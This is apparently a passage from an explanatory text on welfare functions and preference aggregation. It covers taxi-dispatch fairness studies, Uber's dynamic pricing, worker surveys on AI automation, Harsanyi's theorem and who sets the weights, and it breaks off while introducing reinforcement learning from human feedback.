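The formula above also adds up the drivers' incomes, which is only one way to combine them. Suppose a platform with three drivers compares three invented policies. *Nearest* always sends the closest driver, *Levelling* favours whoever has earned least, and *Blend* sends the closest driver unless another has earned far less. The table shows hourly incomes in pounds.

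| Policy | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Sum | Lowest income | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 24 | 18 | 9 | **51** | 9 | 3,888 |
| Levelling | 17 | 16 | 15 | 48 | **15** | 4,080 |
| Blend | 20 | 17 | 13 | 50 | 13 | **4,420** |

Each of the last three columns is a welfare function, and each selects a different policy:

- *sum: W = u₁ + u₂ + u₃*
- *worst-off: W = min(u₁, u₂, u₃)*
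- *product: W = u₁ × u₂ × u₃*

The case for the sum is that a pound should count the same whoever earns it. The economist John Harsanyi's argument from uncertainty also supports the sum, since a driver who did not know which of the three she would be could expect £17 an hour under Nearest, £16.67 under Blend and £16 under Levelling. One objection is that a pound matters more to someone on £9 than to someone on £24. A utilitarian can accept this and add up utilities instead of pounds, but that requires comparing how much money matters to different people.

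The worst-off function gives priority to the person with the strongest complaint, here driver 3. It is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged members of society. His argument concerned a society's basic institutions, not decisions such as taxi dispatch. The function's weakness is that it ignores everyone else, so it would rank Levelling above a policy that paid £40, £40 and £14.

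The product of the drivers' incomes gives the same weight to a given percentage change for any driver. Moving from Levelling to Blend raises two drivers' incomes by 18% and 6% and cuts driver 3's by 13%, so the product rises by 8%. Moving on to Nearest would cut driver 3's income by another 31%, which outweighs the others' gains. Maximising the product gives the same result as maximising the sum of utilities that grow with the logarithm of income, so it suits someone who accepts the objection to adding pounds but does not want to give the worst-off absolute priority.

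The product also depends on where zero is set. Suppose each driver spends £11 an hour on fuel, insurance and the car. Blend then leaves them with £9, £6 and £2 an hour, a product of 108, while Levelling leaves them with £6, £5 and £4, a product of 120. Under Nearest, driver 3 loses money. Levelling now has the highest product, although nothing about the drivers' work has changed. The sum and the worst-off function still select the same policies, because under each, equal costs lower every policy's score by the same amount. Bargaining theory, which also uses the product, sets zero at what each party would get without an agreement.

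A platform that sets pay as well as dispatch may not have to choose among these policies. It could use Nearest and move £6 an hour from driver 1 and £1 from driver 2 to driver 3. They would then earn £18, £17 and £16, each £1 more than under Levelling. Drivers might have less reason to work at busy times and places, so some of the gain could disappear. Still, sending a distant taxi only to even out incomes is wasteful if a bonus could do the same.

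### A month of taxi trips under different rules

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) tested dispatch rules on a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The app had always sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, and the bottom tenth earned almost nothing. Only about 20% of the available capacity was in use, so when one driver got a job, several others usually missed out on it.

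The researchers measured a driver's income as the kilometres driven with passengers minus the kilometres driven to reach them, and a customer's wait by the distance to the taxi. Their main method matches all current requests at once, and looks for the matches that minimise this total:

*λ × inequality among drivers + (1 − λ) × inequality among customers*

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. The formula does not include the company's revenue, but the program has to serve every request, which protects revenue before fairness is considered. The table compares the results with those of the nearest-driver rule. The inequality index is 0 when all drivers earn the same.

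| Rule | Drivers' total income | Total pickup distance | Inequality index for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver first | – | – | 0.137 |
| Worst-off driver first | −41% | +190% | 0.001 |
| Joint matching, λ = 0 | +1.0% | −4.6% | 0.139 |
| Joint matching, λ = 0.5 | +1.0% | −4.3% | 0.134 |
| Joint matching, λ = 1 | +0.3% | −1.3% | 0.119 |

The worst-off-first rule lets the driver with the lowest income so far pick the best available job. It made incomes almost equal, but the average pickup distance rose from about 1.6 to 4.6 km. The income drivers lost almost exactly matches this extra unpaid driving. Each driver ended up with about 59% of the old average income. The lower-earning half had previously averaged 56% of it, so they gained very little as a group, while the upper half lost more than half their income. The rule also ignored hours, so people who worked longer earned less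 per hour. These results count against the rule more than against the worst-off welfare function, because the rule assigns one job at a time without considering how the driving adds up.

With λ = 1, joint matching lowers inequality by 13% compared with the nearest-driver rule, while drivers earn slightly more and customers wait slightly less. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, cites the study as evidence that fairness can increase efficiency instead of reducing it. However, Sühr and colleagues call the shorter waits an artefact of their data, in which drivers happened to end up closer to later customers.

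The choice of baseline also makes the drawbacks of fairness look smaller than they are. The records don't identify returning customers, so with λ = 0 the formula simply minimises the total pickup distance for current requests. That alone works better than letting each customer take the nearest taxi. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cuts inequality by about 14.5%, but it also lengthens pickups by 3.4% and lowers drivers' income by 0.7%, a trade many people would accept.

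The reduction in inequality is small partly because of how the formula measures inequality. The program adds up how far each driver's income falls short of the top earner's. If the top earner has 100 km and two other drivers have 60 and 20, a job worth 5 km lowers the total shortfall by 5 whichever of the two gets it, so the formula does not favour the poorer driver. It only holds back drivers who would overtake the top earner. For everyone else, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising total income. Squaring each shortfall would have favoured the poorer driver.

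In a version designed to equalise hourly income, inequality in hourly income rose more than fivefold with λ = 1. One job raises the hourly average of a driver who has worked 10 hours much more than that of a driver who has worked 100, so the program kept assigning jobs to newcomers. Drivers who had been active for more than nine days earned close to nothing per hour. With λ = 0.5, the customers' half of the formula prevented this, and the rule did better than nearest-driver dispatch on every measure.

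In theory, a platform can sometimes treat people more equally without reducing the total value of its matches. Plaut (2020), in *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets*, proves that a platform can maximise the total value of every round of matches and still keep envy very low. Nobody would prefer another person's history of matches to their own once a single match is removed from the other person's history. The proof assumes that the two people in a match always value it equally and that only two values are possible. Taxi trips don't fit these assumptions well, since a driver may happily cross town for a long, well-paid ride that the customer values less because of the wait.

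Better coordination can also create gains to share. *Informal and Privatized Transit* (2026) models drivers in Nalasopara, India, who choose their own routes. In the model, which is fitted to local data, the drivers earn 9–23% less in total and serve 9–29% fewer riders than they would under the best central plan.

*HCRide* (2025), a more recent dispatch system, minimises passengers' waiting time and tries to spread it fairly, with drivers' preferences as a constraint. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model to assign orders, and gives it each driver's earnings, completed orders and idle time so that it can favour low earners. Using a language model makes the trade-off harder to inspect than it is in a formula with a set weight, such as λ = 0.5, because a prompt to balance distance and fairness does not show how many extra minutes of waiting the model will allow.

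All of these results come from simulations or proofs. Sühr and colleagues assumed that drivers and passengers accept every match. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) warns against using its methods on real drivers without enough testing.

### The company's share

A fixed commission ties the company's income to the driver's. When Uber kept 25% of each UK fare, a higher fare raised the driver's pay in proportion. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber.

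Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25% after the change, as the company says, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its cut was also larger on more expensive trips, so its share of total fares was higher than its average cut per trip. For example, if Uber took nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare, its average cut would be 25%, but it would keep £20 of the £50, or 40%. Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. They don't mention adjusting these two figures for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase was probably smaller.

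How much drivers lost depends on what counts as an hour of work. If waiting time counts, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14% between the year before the change and the year after, from £22.20 to £19.06. If only the time spent driving to and carrying passengers counts, as Uber prefers, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Recruiting so many drivers that they spend half the day waiting would get customers their cars faster, but a dispatch system that used Uber's definition would record hardly any harm to drivers.

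The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused these losses, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The drivers had also joined a scheme run by a workers' rights group, so people with grievances may be over-represented. The evidence on how Uber splits fares is stronger, because the pricing system directly determines the split.

### Asking drivers, platform staff and regulators

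Drivers had no say in the switch to dynamic pricing, but researchers have asked them what they would change. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues held focus groups and design sessions with 24 drivers for *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (2022). Twenty of the drivers needed the income for basic expenses. Many disliked Uber's Quests, which pay a bonus for completing a set number of rides within a set time. Uber offers different Quests to different drivers without explaining why, and a driver who completes 98% of the required rides gets no bonus.

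One driver proposed a "build your own Quest" menu. Drivers would choose a type of trip, such as airport trips or short rides, and Uber would set the bonus based on expected demand. This would let drivers choose work that suits them and still give Uber a way to direct them to customers. Others wanted partial bonuses for partly completed Quests. The drivers tried to consider the company's and customers' interests, but only drivers took part, so the study can't show whether Uber would have agreed.

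Hsieh, Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being*, put the same problems to three groups: 8 gig workers, 7 regulators and advocates, and 5 platform employees. Each group met separately so that workers could speak freely. In every workshop, participants discussed five invented cases, such as a driver without childcare and a courier refused use of restaurant bathrooms, and ranked possible solutions. The table shows how many workshops placed each proposal among their most liked (for) or least liked (against).

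| Proposal | Workers (2 workshops) | Regulators and advocates (3) | Platform staff (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend other work during slow months | 2 for | 3 for | 3 for |
| Platform runs a childcare programme | 2 for | 2 for | 1 for |
| Platform organises events to create work in slow months | 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against |
| Law requires restaurants to open bathrooms to couriers | 2 for | 2 for | – |
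| Law stops platforms sending drivers to high-crime areas | 2 against | 2 against | 3 against |

The groups agreed most readily on measures that cost platforms little. They also rejected the ban on deliveries to high-crime areas, which would have cut workers' income and stigmatised the neighbourhoods. Surprisingly, both worker workshops rated higher hourly pay among the worst answers to the childcare problem.

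Workers and regulators also disagreed. Workers wanted platforms to adapt to each person's circumstances, while regulators worried about special treatment for particular groups. One regulator asked whether help for a single mother should extend to single fathers, or to people caring for elderly parents. Regulators encouraged strikes and other collective action, but workers feared losing income and were uncomfortable pooling their savings to support a strike.

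Hsieh and colleagues averaged the rankings across workshops, which works like the Borda rule with one vote per workshop. One platform workshop had a single participant, who therefore counted as much as all five workers in another workshop. Platform staff had three votes in total and workers had two, although there were more workers. The researchers didn't intend the averages as a binding vote, but anyone who uses them to set priorities should reweight them first.

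A platform can in any case block a proposal that wins the vote. Seven of the eight workshops said that platforms should be responsible for solving the childcare problem, but platform staff gave several reasons for not acting:

- One feature could take three engineers six months and cost $650,000.
- Customers compare apps, and would leave if fares rose to pay for benefits.
- A smaller cut for the company would mean job losses among its own staff.
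- Treating drivers more like employees could help them argue in court that they are employees.

A platform may veto even a cheap benefit if offering it could weaken the company's position in court. The regulators and some platform staff therefore suggested changing the incentives, for example with tax breaks for platforms that provide benefits, and participants in one platform workshop proposed a new legal category between contractor and employee. Staff also said that platforms lobby hard against mandates. None of the five platform participants, who included a recruiter and a former e-commerce employee, was negotiating for a company, so their objections are only a rough guide to what a platform would refuse.

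Consultation of this kind is typical. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consult stakeholders on particular details but do not let them make the main decisions. Stein, Goel and colleagues (2023) note that proposals for fairer platforms leave open how to support them if the platforms won't cooperate. One answer is to collect workers' own data, which Binns and colleagues' audit shows can work without the company's consent. Such data can strengthen a case for higher pay, but the company still sets the pay. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explores data-sharing as a way to help workers and inform policy.

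### Drivers who have quit and customers priced out

Suppose driver 3 in the earlier example leaves because the work pays only £9 an hour. Even if the other two earn no more than before, the platform's records for Nearest would then include only incomes of £24 and £18. The average would rise from £17 to £21, and the lowest income would be £18, higher than under Levelling. A worst-off function applied only to the remaining drivers would therefore reward the platform for driving out the lowest earner.

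Real studies also leave out drivers who quit. Binns and colleagues compared pay before and after dynamic pricing for the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, and found that 93 of them earned less per hour afterwards. Including drivers who quit because of the change would probably make the losses look worse, although some may have left for better jobs.

Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that 75% of people who complete at least one trip as a driver stop within a year. In their own study, 19 of the 24 participants had been driving for more than a year, which probably helps explain why several wanted platforms to reward loyalty and disliked the generous bonuses for newcomers. People who had quit after three months might have cared more about pay in the first weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias toward long-term drivers.

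Chicago publishes data on ride-hailing trips but leaves out driver IDs, so *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) had to simulate which trips might have made up one driver's day. The simulation can give a plausible spread of earnings, but it can't show who stopped driving or why.

Customers who stop using the service also disappear from the data. Suppose eight customers wait 5 minutes and two in a distant suburb wait 20, an average of 8 minutes. If fares rise and those two stop using the app, the average wait falls to 5 minutes and the service appears to have improved. The taxi records that Sühr and colleagues used contain only trips that took place. Hsieh and colleagues' workshops had no customer group, so the main evidence about what customers would pay came from platform staff, who had a reason to stress that fares could not rise.

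One remedy is to measure everyone's gain against what they would have without the platform. *Informal and Privatized Transit* does this for riders in a broader version of its welfare measure, which adds drivers' profits to riders' gains over their next-best option. Under such a measure, a customer who switches to a slow bus is counted as losing the extra value the ride had for her over the bus, instead of being left out of the average. A platform can't calculate this from its own records, because those records don't show what people do after they close the app. A city or a union could survey former drivers and customers, which none of these studies did.

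## Surveys of which tasks workers want automated

A survey can reach drivers who have quit and no longer appear in a platform's records, and it can ask people about AI systems that don't exist yet. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations in early 2025 which of their computer tasks they would hand over to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task with software tools. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks.

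The tasks come from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. One task for credit analysts, for example, is studying financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. Workers first described their jobs aloud in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether its automation would threaten their job. They then imagined an AI that could do the whole task and rated how much they would want it to do so, as 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) or 5 (entirely).

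The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues describe as a positive attitude to automation. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1%. Only 7.1% of all tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might put them out of work.

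The 46.1% figure depends on treating 3 as the dividing line, although the scale has no neutral point. A worker who answers "slightly" still wants some automation. If an average above 2 counted as positive, the share would be 93.8%.

Workers who do the same task also disagree widely. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. The survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average, so chance alone would typically shift a task's average by about 0.4 points, more than the typical true difference between tasks of about 0.26 points. With a different set of workers, many tasks with averages near 3 would probably have fallen on the other side of 3. The 5% figure rises to 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers selected these for agreement among raters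 and distance from the overall average, and selecting tasks this way would raise the figure in almost any data.

Workers also rated how much people would need to work with the AI on each task, from not at all to continuously. For 47.5% of tasks, they chose a higher level of human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a wish for more control. But workers were rating what the task would need, so a worker who merely expects the AI to make mistakes would give the same answer as one who wants to keep the work.

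### Four zones

For the other half of the study, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how well the AI of the time could do each task. At least two rated each one, and they agreed moderately well. Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Workers' wish for automation | AI capability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | High | High | 43.1% |
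| Red light | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The two zones where workers want automation contain 55.8% of the tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks have an average rating above 3. The boundary between high and low desire for automation must therefore be at 3 or below, so some tasks in the green-light zone have an average rating of "moderate" or lower.

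To see where start-ups were active, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match tasks with 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. The red-light and low-priority zones received 41.0% of the matches, which they call a critical mismatch. However, these zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so the start-ups were spread about as they would be if they ignored workers' wishes. This supports the complaint that investment doesn't follow those wishes, but not the stronger complaint that it favours unwanted automation. The researchers also counted companies, not money or customers.

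The capability ratings are now out of date. In early 2025, the experts considered mathematicians one of only two occupations in which most tasks needed continuous human involvement, but AI's progress in mathematics has since overturned that judgement. As AI improves, R&D-opportunity tasks move into the green-light zone and low-priority tasks move into the red-light zone. If AI could do all 844 tasks, 55.8% would be in the green-light zone and the other 44.2% would be in the red-light zone, where workers don't want automation but technical limits would no longer prevent it.

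The 41.0% figure doesn't depend on the capability ratings, because it covers every task that workers are reluctant to hand over, whether or not AI can do it. But workers' wishes may also have changed. In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Among them, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23% feared that it would replace them. Improvements in AI should reduce this distrust but may well increase the fear of being replaced.

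Usage data would have given a different picture. The ten occupations whose workers most favoured automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25, although some of these occupations may have few workers. The zones also leave out employers and the public. A credit analyst may want to automate a loan decision that the applicant would want a person to make, and the bank may have its own reasons to keep a person responsible.

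### What workers and developers want AI to be like

Workers may want help with a task and still dislike the help they get. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers how an AI system should behave when it assists with a task. The participants rated 171 tasks on twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as straightforward versus polite, using a five-point scale. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o imitate both groups and rate 10,131 tasks in 19 sectors. The table shows some results from these simulated ratings.

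| Workers preferred | Developers preferred | Sectors with a clear gap | Average gap in those sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 16 | 1.6 points |
| Tolerant | Strict | 5 | 0.9 points |
| Practical | Imaginative | 2 | 0.8 points |
| Flexible | Determined | 9 | 0.7 points |
| Personalised | Personalised | 0 | – |
| Comprehensive | Comprehensive | 0 | – |

The preference for straightforward systems is the best supported, because human ratings of the original 171 tasks show almost the same gap. That gap was largest in fields such as production and engineering, where a vague answer can waste materials or cause a structural failure. The gap between practical and imaginative appeared in only two sectors, so it is weak evidence about workers in general. Where the only evidence is simulated, the same language model simulated both sides, and some of the difference may come from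 its stereotypes of developers.

The developers worked in engineering or research jobs and came from an online survey panel, so they had not necessarily built the tools these workers used. The researchers also did not survey the managers who choose and buy such systems.

Ranjit and colleagues also found that the tasks AI is most likely to affect tend to be ones workers associate with happiness and freedom in how they do them. The differences were small on average, but they matter because workers in the Stanford survey were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed.

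A follow-up study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), attributes 83% of the workplace incidents it analysed to systems with traits that workers did not want. A language model judged from news reports whether each system had such a trait and whether the incident would probably have happened without it. The model had twelve pairs of traits to choose from, so it could easily find one that fit. Almost any error, for example, could count as a system being too simple when the worker wanted precision. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that asking workers about traits would have prevented the incidents.

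### Choosing between invented systems

A conjoint study forces people to make trade-offs, as the shift workers did when they compared whole schedules. Researchers invent systems with several features that vary at random and ask people which system they prefer. One system might be voluntary but require two days of training, while the other is compulsory and requires none. Researchers can't tell from a single answer which feature decided it. Over thousands of answers, though, differences in the other features average out, so researchers can compare how often people choose voluntary and compulsory systems.

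In May 2026, Lünich, Keller and colleagues used this method with about 2,800 employees in Germany (*Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026). Employees cared most about deciding for themselves when to use the AI, and they clearly rejected compulsory use. Workload and training came next. Employees wanted systems that reduced their work, or at least didn't add to it, and practical training that took limited time. The quality of the AI's output, the monitoring of its use and its effects on social contact also influenced their choices, but less.

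The importance of a feature in a conjoint study depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Monitoring will look more important if they compare constant recording with no monitoring than if they compare occasional checks with none. A low importance score for monitoring therefore doesn't show that employees hardly mind it.

Conjoint averages can also hide what a majority prefers. Suppose five employees choose between systems that differ only in workload and monitoring. Two always choose an unmonitored system over a monitored one, and consider workload only when monitoring is the same. The other three choose the lower workload. When workloads are equal, they mildly prefer monitoring, because the logs could clear them if the AI makes a mistake. Across all possible pairs, with a coin toss when the two systems are identical, the employees choose an unmonitored system 52.5% of the times it appears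 and a monitored one 47.5%. The average favors unmonitored systems, although three of the five employees prefer monitoring. As under the Borda rule, a strong preference counts for more than a mild one. That may be reasonable, but a company that reports "employees oppose monitoring" would be hiding this weighting.

### Where the public, workers and employers agree

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, is unusual in putting the same questions to workers, employers and the public. The April 2026 survey covered 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees and 2,000 members of the British public, 1,215 of them workers. Several questions offered two opposing policies and stated the downside of each. The table gives the percentage who chose the policy shown, followed by the percentage who chose the alternative. The rest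 said they didn't know.

| Policy and alternative | Public | Workers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, or let them develop AI as fast as possible | 66–13 | 65–16 | 66–29 |
| Protect jobs and conditions, or encourage adoption for growth | 53–22 | 52–25 | 48–47 |
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI to fund retraining, or leave them untaxed | 53–21 | 53–24 | 49–43 |
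| Raise pay when AI makes workers more productive, or let employers keep the gains | 58–16 | 58–19 | 58–36 |

The groups hardly differ when the percentages include people with no opinion. About a quarter of the public had no opinion on most of these questions, compared with 5–7% of employers. Among those who chose a side, 71% of the public, 68% of workers and 51% of employers would put jobs before growth. Whether the groups agree therefore depends on how an analyst treats people who don't know. Leaving them out assumes that they would divide like everyone else, which is doubtful for people who may not have thought about the question.

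The groups differ much more in what they expect from AI. Seventy-one percent of employers were excited about AI making jobs in their organisation easier or more interesting, but only 35% of workers felt this about their own job. And 66% of employers thought AI would create enough new jobs and opportunities to make up for those lost, compared with 28% of the public.

Although 58% of employers said that workers should share in productivity gains through higher pay, only 14% of the businesses that had seen gains from AI reported raising pay or bonuses. Some gains may be too recent or too small to share. Still, employers who sincerely believe that companies in general should share gains may not agree to do so when negotiating for their own company.

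### The choice hidden in an average

Averages like those in the Stanford survey seem to add nothing to people's answers, but they depend on the number attached to each label. Suppose five workers rate two tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average if "entirely" scores 7 instead of 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Median | 1 | 3 |
| Share who answered "a lot" or "entirely" | 40% | 0% |

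With the usual scores, the workers want task B automated more than task A. If "entirely" scores above 5.5, the order reverses. A score of 7 also raises task A's average from below 3 to above it, which could move the task from the red-light zone to the green-light zone even though no worker has changed their answer. The wording on the form ranks "entirely" above "a lot", but it doesn't establish that the step between them is as large as the step from "slightly" to "moderately".

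Some comparisons between tasks hold under any scoring that keeps the labels in order. One task cannot rank below another if, for every label, at least as many people chose that label or a higher one for it. Tasks A and B fail this test because more people want A automated "a lot" or "entirely", while more want B automated at least "slightly". If analysts publish the full spread of answers, readers can check which comparisons hold. Medians avoid the scoring problem, but in this example the median does not reflect how strongly two of the five want task A automated.

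The average also assumes that one worker's "a lot" means as much as another's, which is an interpersonal comparison. The economist Kasy explains in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) that people's choices can show which of two outcomes is better for a person, but not whether she gains more than someone else loses. If all her utilities were ten times larger, she would still make the same choices.

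Economists often use money as a common unit, asking what change in income would be as good or bad for a person as the change being assessed. But a pound can matter more to someone who earns less, so adding up these amounts favours richer people.

Another approach, which Kasy traces to John Rawls and Amartya Sen, compares people's resources or real opportunities, such as income, health and rights. An outsider can observe many of these. But two workers with the same pay and hours may feel very differently about losing a task, and comparing their resources would not show this difference.

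### Harsanyi's theorem

If the utilities are available, it may seem that mathematics should settle how to combine them. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that does so up to a point. It concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, such as a system that has a 50% chance of improving a service and a 50% chance of disrupting it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
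- The collective ranking of lotteries follows expected utility too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking treats them as equal.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the collective value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant*

If the collective ranking must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights can all be positive.

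The assumptions together require collective value to be a sum. By the third assumption, it can depend only on people's utilities, since two lotteries that are equally good for each person must rank equally. Now take a coin toss between outcomes X and Y. Each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for X and Y, and by the second assumption, the collective value of the coin toss is halfway between the collective values of X and Y. Averaging each person's utilities must therefore average the collective values too, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. The product of utilities, one of the welfare functions in the taxi example, fails this test. If X gives two people utilities of 9 and 1 and Y gives them 1 and 9, both outcomes have a product of 9, but the coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25.

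The theorem does not determine the weights, because any set of positive weights meets all its assumptions. People's choices between lotteries do not fix the zero point or unit of their utilities, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all the employer's utilities and halving the employer's weight leaves the collective ranking unchanged. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the unit it applies to, and matching units between people requires an interpersonal comparison.

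Suppose that automating a task would give the employer +6, the workers −4 and the public +1, compared with leaving it alone.

| Weights | Employer | Workers | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, with each group counting as 1 | +6 | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| 30%, 60% and 10% | +1.8 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The total favours automation when the three groups have equal weights, but not when workers have 60%, employers 30% and the public 10%. If the public's weight stays at 10%, the total turns against automation once the workers' weight passes 55%. Changing the units can matter just as much. If the employer's scale were twice as coarse, its gain would be +3 and the total with equal weights would be zero.

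The theorem's assumptions can also be disputed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility to the collective ranking. Suppose two equally deserving workers want the only permanent day shift. If giving it to either is equally good, the assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them outright. Many people would think the coin toss fairer. A defender can reply that being treated fairly is part of each worker's utility, but then the utilities must depend on how the employer decided as well as who got the shift.

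It is also unrealistic to assume that employers and the public assign the same probabilities to outcomes, given how differently they answered the King's College question about new jobs. When people disagree about what will happen, they can all support a system for incompatible reasons. An employer might want the system because management expects to cut jobs, while the workers might accept it because they expect no cuts. One side is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to adopt the system.

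### Who should set the weights?

A company that never discusses weights still acts as if it had some. For small changes, Kasy writes the effect on social welfare as a sum:

*change in social welfare = ω₁ × change for person 1 + ω₂ × change for person 2 + …*

Each ω shows how much a small gain for that person counts. Kasy points out that one can also work out which weights would justify the decisions a society has made, and treat those weights as a measure of who holds power. In the example above, suppose a company goes ahead and gives its own points and the public's the same weight. The decision then counts as an improvement only if a worker's point has less than 1.75 times that weight. One decision gives only a loose limit, but a record of many would narrow it.

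The simplest proposal is to give every person the same weight. A small benefit to a large group can then outweigh a serious harm to a small one. If automation takes 4 points each from 200 warehouse workers and gives 0.1 each to 10,000 customers, the total gain of 1,000 points exceeds the total loss of 800. Some people would accept that result, since the customers' gains are real. But someone must still decide who counts, and Kasy asks whether that should include people abroad and future generations. It is also unclear whether "the employer" means the managers, the shareholders, or everyone whose pension fund owns shares. Giving each group equal weight avoids some of these questions but makes the result depend on how someone defines the groups. In the King's College survey, more than half of "the public" were workers, so separate weights for workers and the public would count many people twice.

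Weights could instead reflect each group's stake in the outcome. This makes sense for votes, which don't measure how much is at stake, although the food charity's participants mostly weighted votes by people's role and knowledge. In a sum of utilities, however, stake weights count stakes twice, because a larger stake already appears as a larger gain or loss. In the automation example, weights of 6 for the employer, 4 for the workers and 1 for the public would give a total of 36 − 16 + 1 = 21. A rule meant to protect those most affected would strengthen the case for automation, because the employer has the most at stake. Every group would also have a reason to exaggerate its stake.

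A third method puts everyone on the same scale, with their best option at 1 and their worst at 0. This prevents people from gaining influence by using larger numbers, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. An employer who would save a little money then counts as much as workers who would lose their jobs. With only two options, the method is a majority vote, and automation wins because both the employer and the public give it 1.

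The method's result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds an overpriced system. The workers rate it at 0, the same as no automation, but the employer rates it at −54 and the public, who would face higher prices, at −9. On the new scale, the employer and the public each give automation 1 and no automation 0.9, while the workers still give them 0 and 1. No automation now wins by 2.8 to 2, because adding the bad option shrinks the difference between the employer's and the public's scores for the two serious options.

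Kasy argues that the people whom an AI system affects in important ways should control its objective democratically, through public debate and binding decisions at many levels of society, not just in national elections. One reason is that a profit-maximising company will choose weights that suit its profits unless unions, regulators or others put pressure on it. Kasy also values self-determination for its own sake, and sees little reason to exclude the workplace from democracy.

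This proposal is the most explicit that choosing weights is a political decision. The objection is that a vote on the weights needs its own voters and voting rule, and majority voting works badly for dividing a fixed total. Suppose the workers, the employer and the public have one vote each and must divide 100 points of weight among themselves. An equal division loses to a deal in which the workers and the public take 50 each. The employer can then offer the public 60 and keep 40, and the workers can respond with a better offer to one of the others. Every division loses to some other division, so whoever sets the agenda again has great influence over the result.

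Requiring all three groups to agree would stop this, but it would also give each group a veto. Vetoes favour the status quo, which in most workplaces means the weights the employer already uses. The groups may agree on weights more easily before they know which systems the weights will apply to, because no group can then be sure which weights would favour it. They would still have to trust each other not to reopen the question the first time one of them dislikes a result.

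## Language models trained on pooled human ratings

When a company designs its own scheduling or monitoring system, its staff can at least argue about how to weigh competing preferences, but the developer of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has already settled many of those trade-offs before the company buys it. Developers train these assistants partly on ratings from many people, which they pool into a single score for each answer. This statistical method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, also acts as a rule for aggregating preferences.

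### From pairs of answers to an assistant

The developer starts with a language model that has learned to write by predicting text. Training on ratings then takes four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, to predict what raters pick.
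4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Step 3 normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is an answer's score and exp(r) is the number e raised to the power r:

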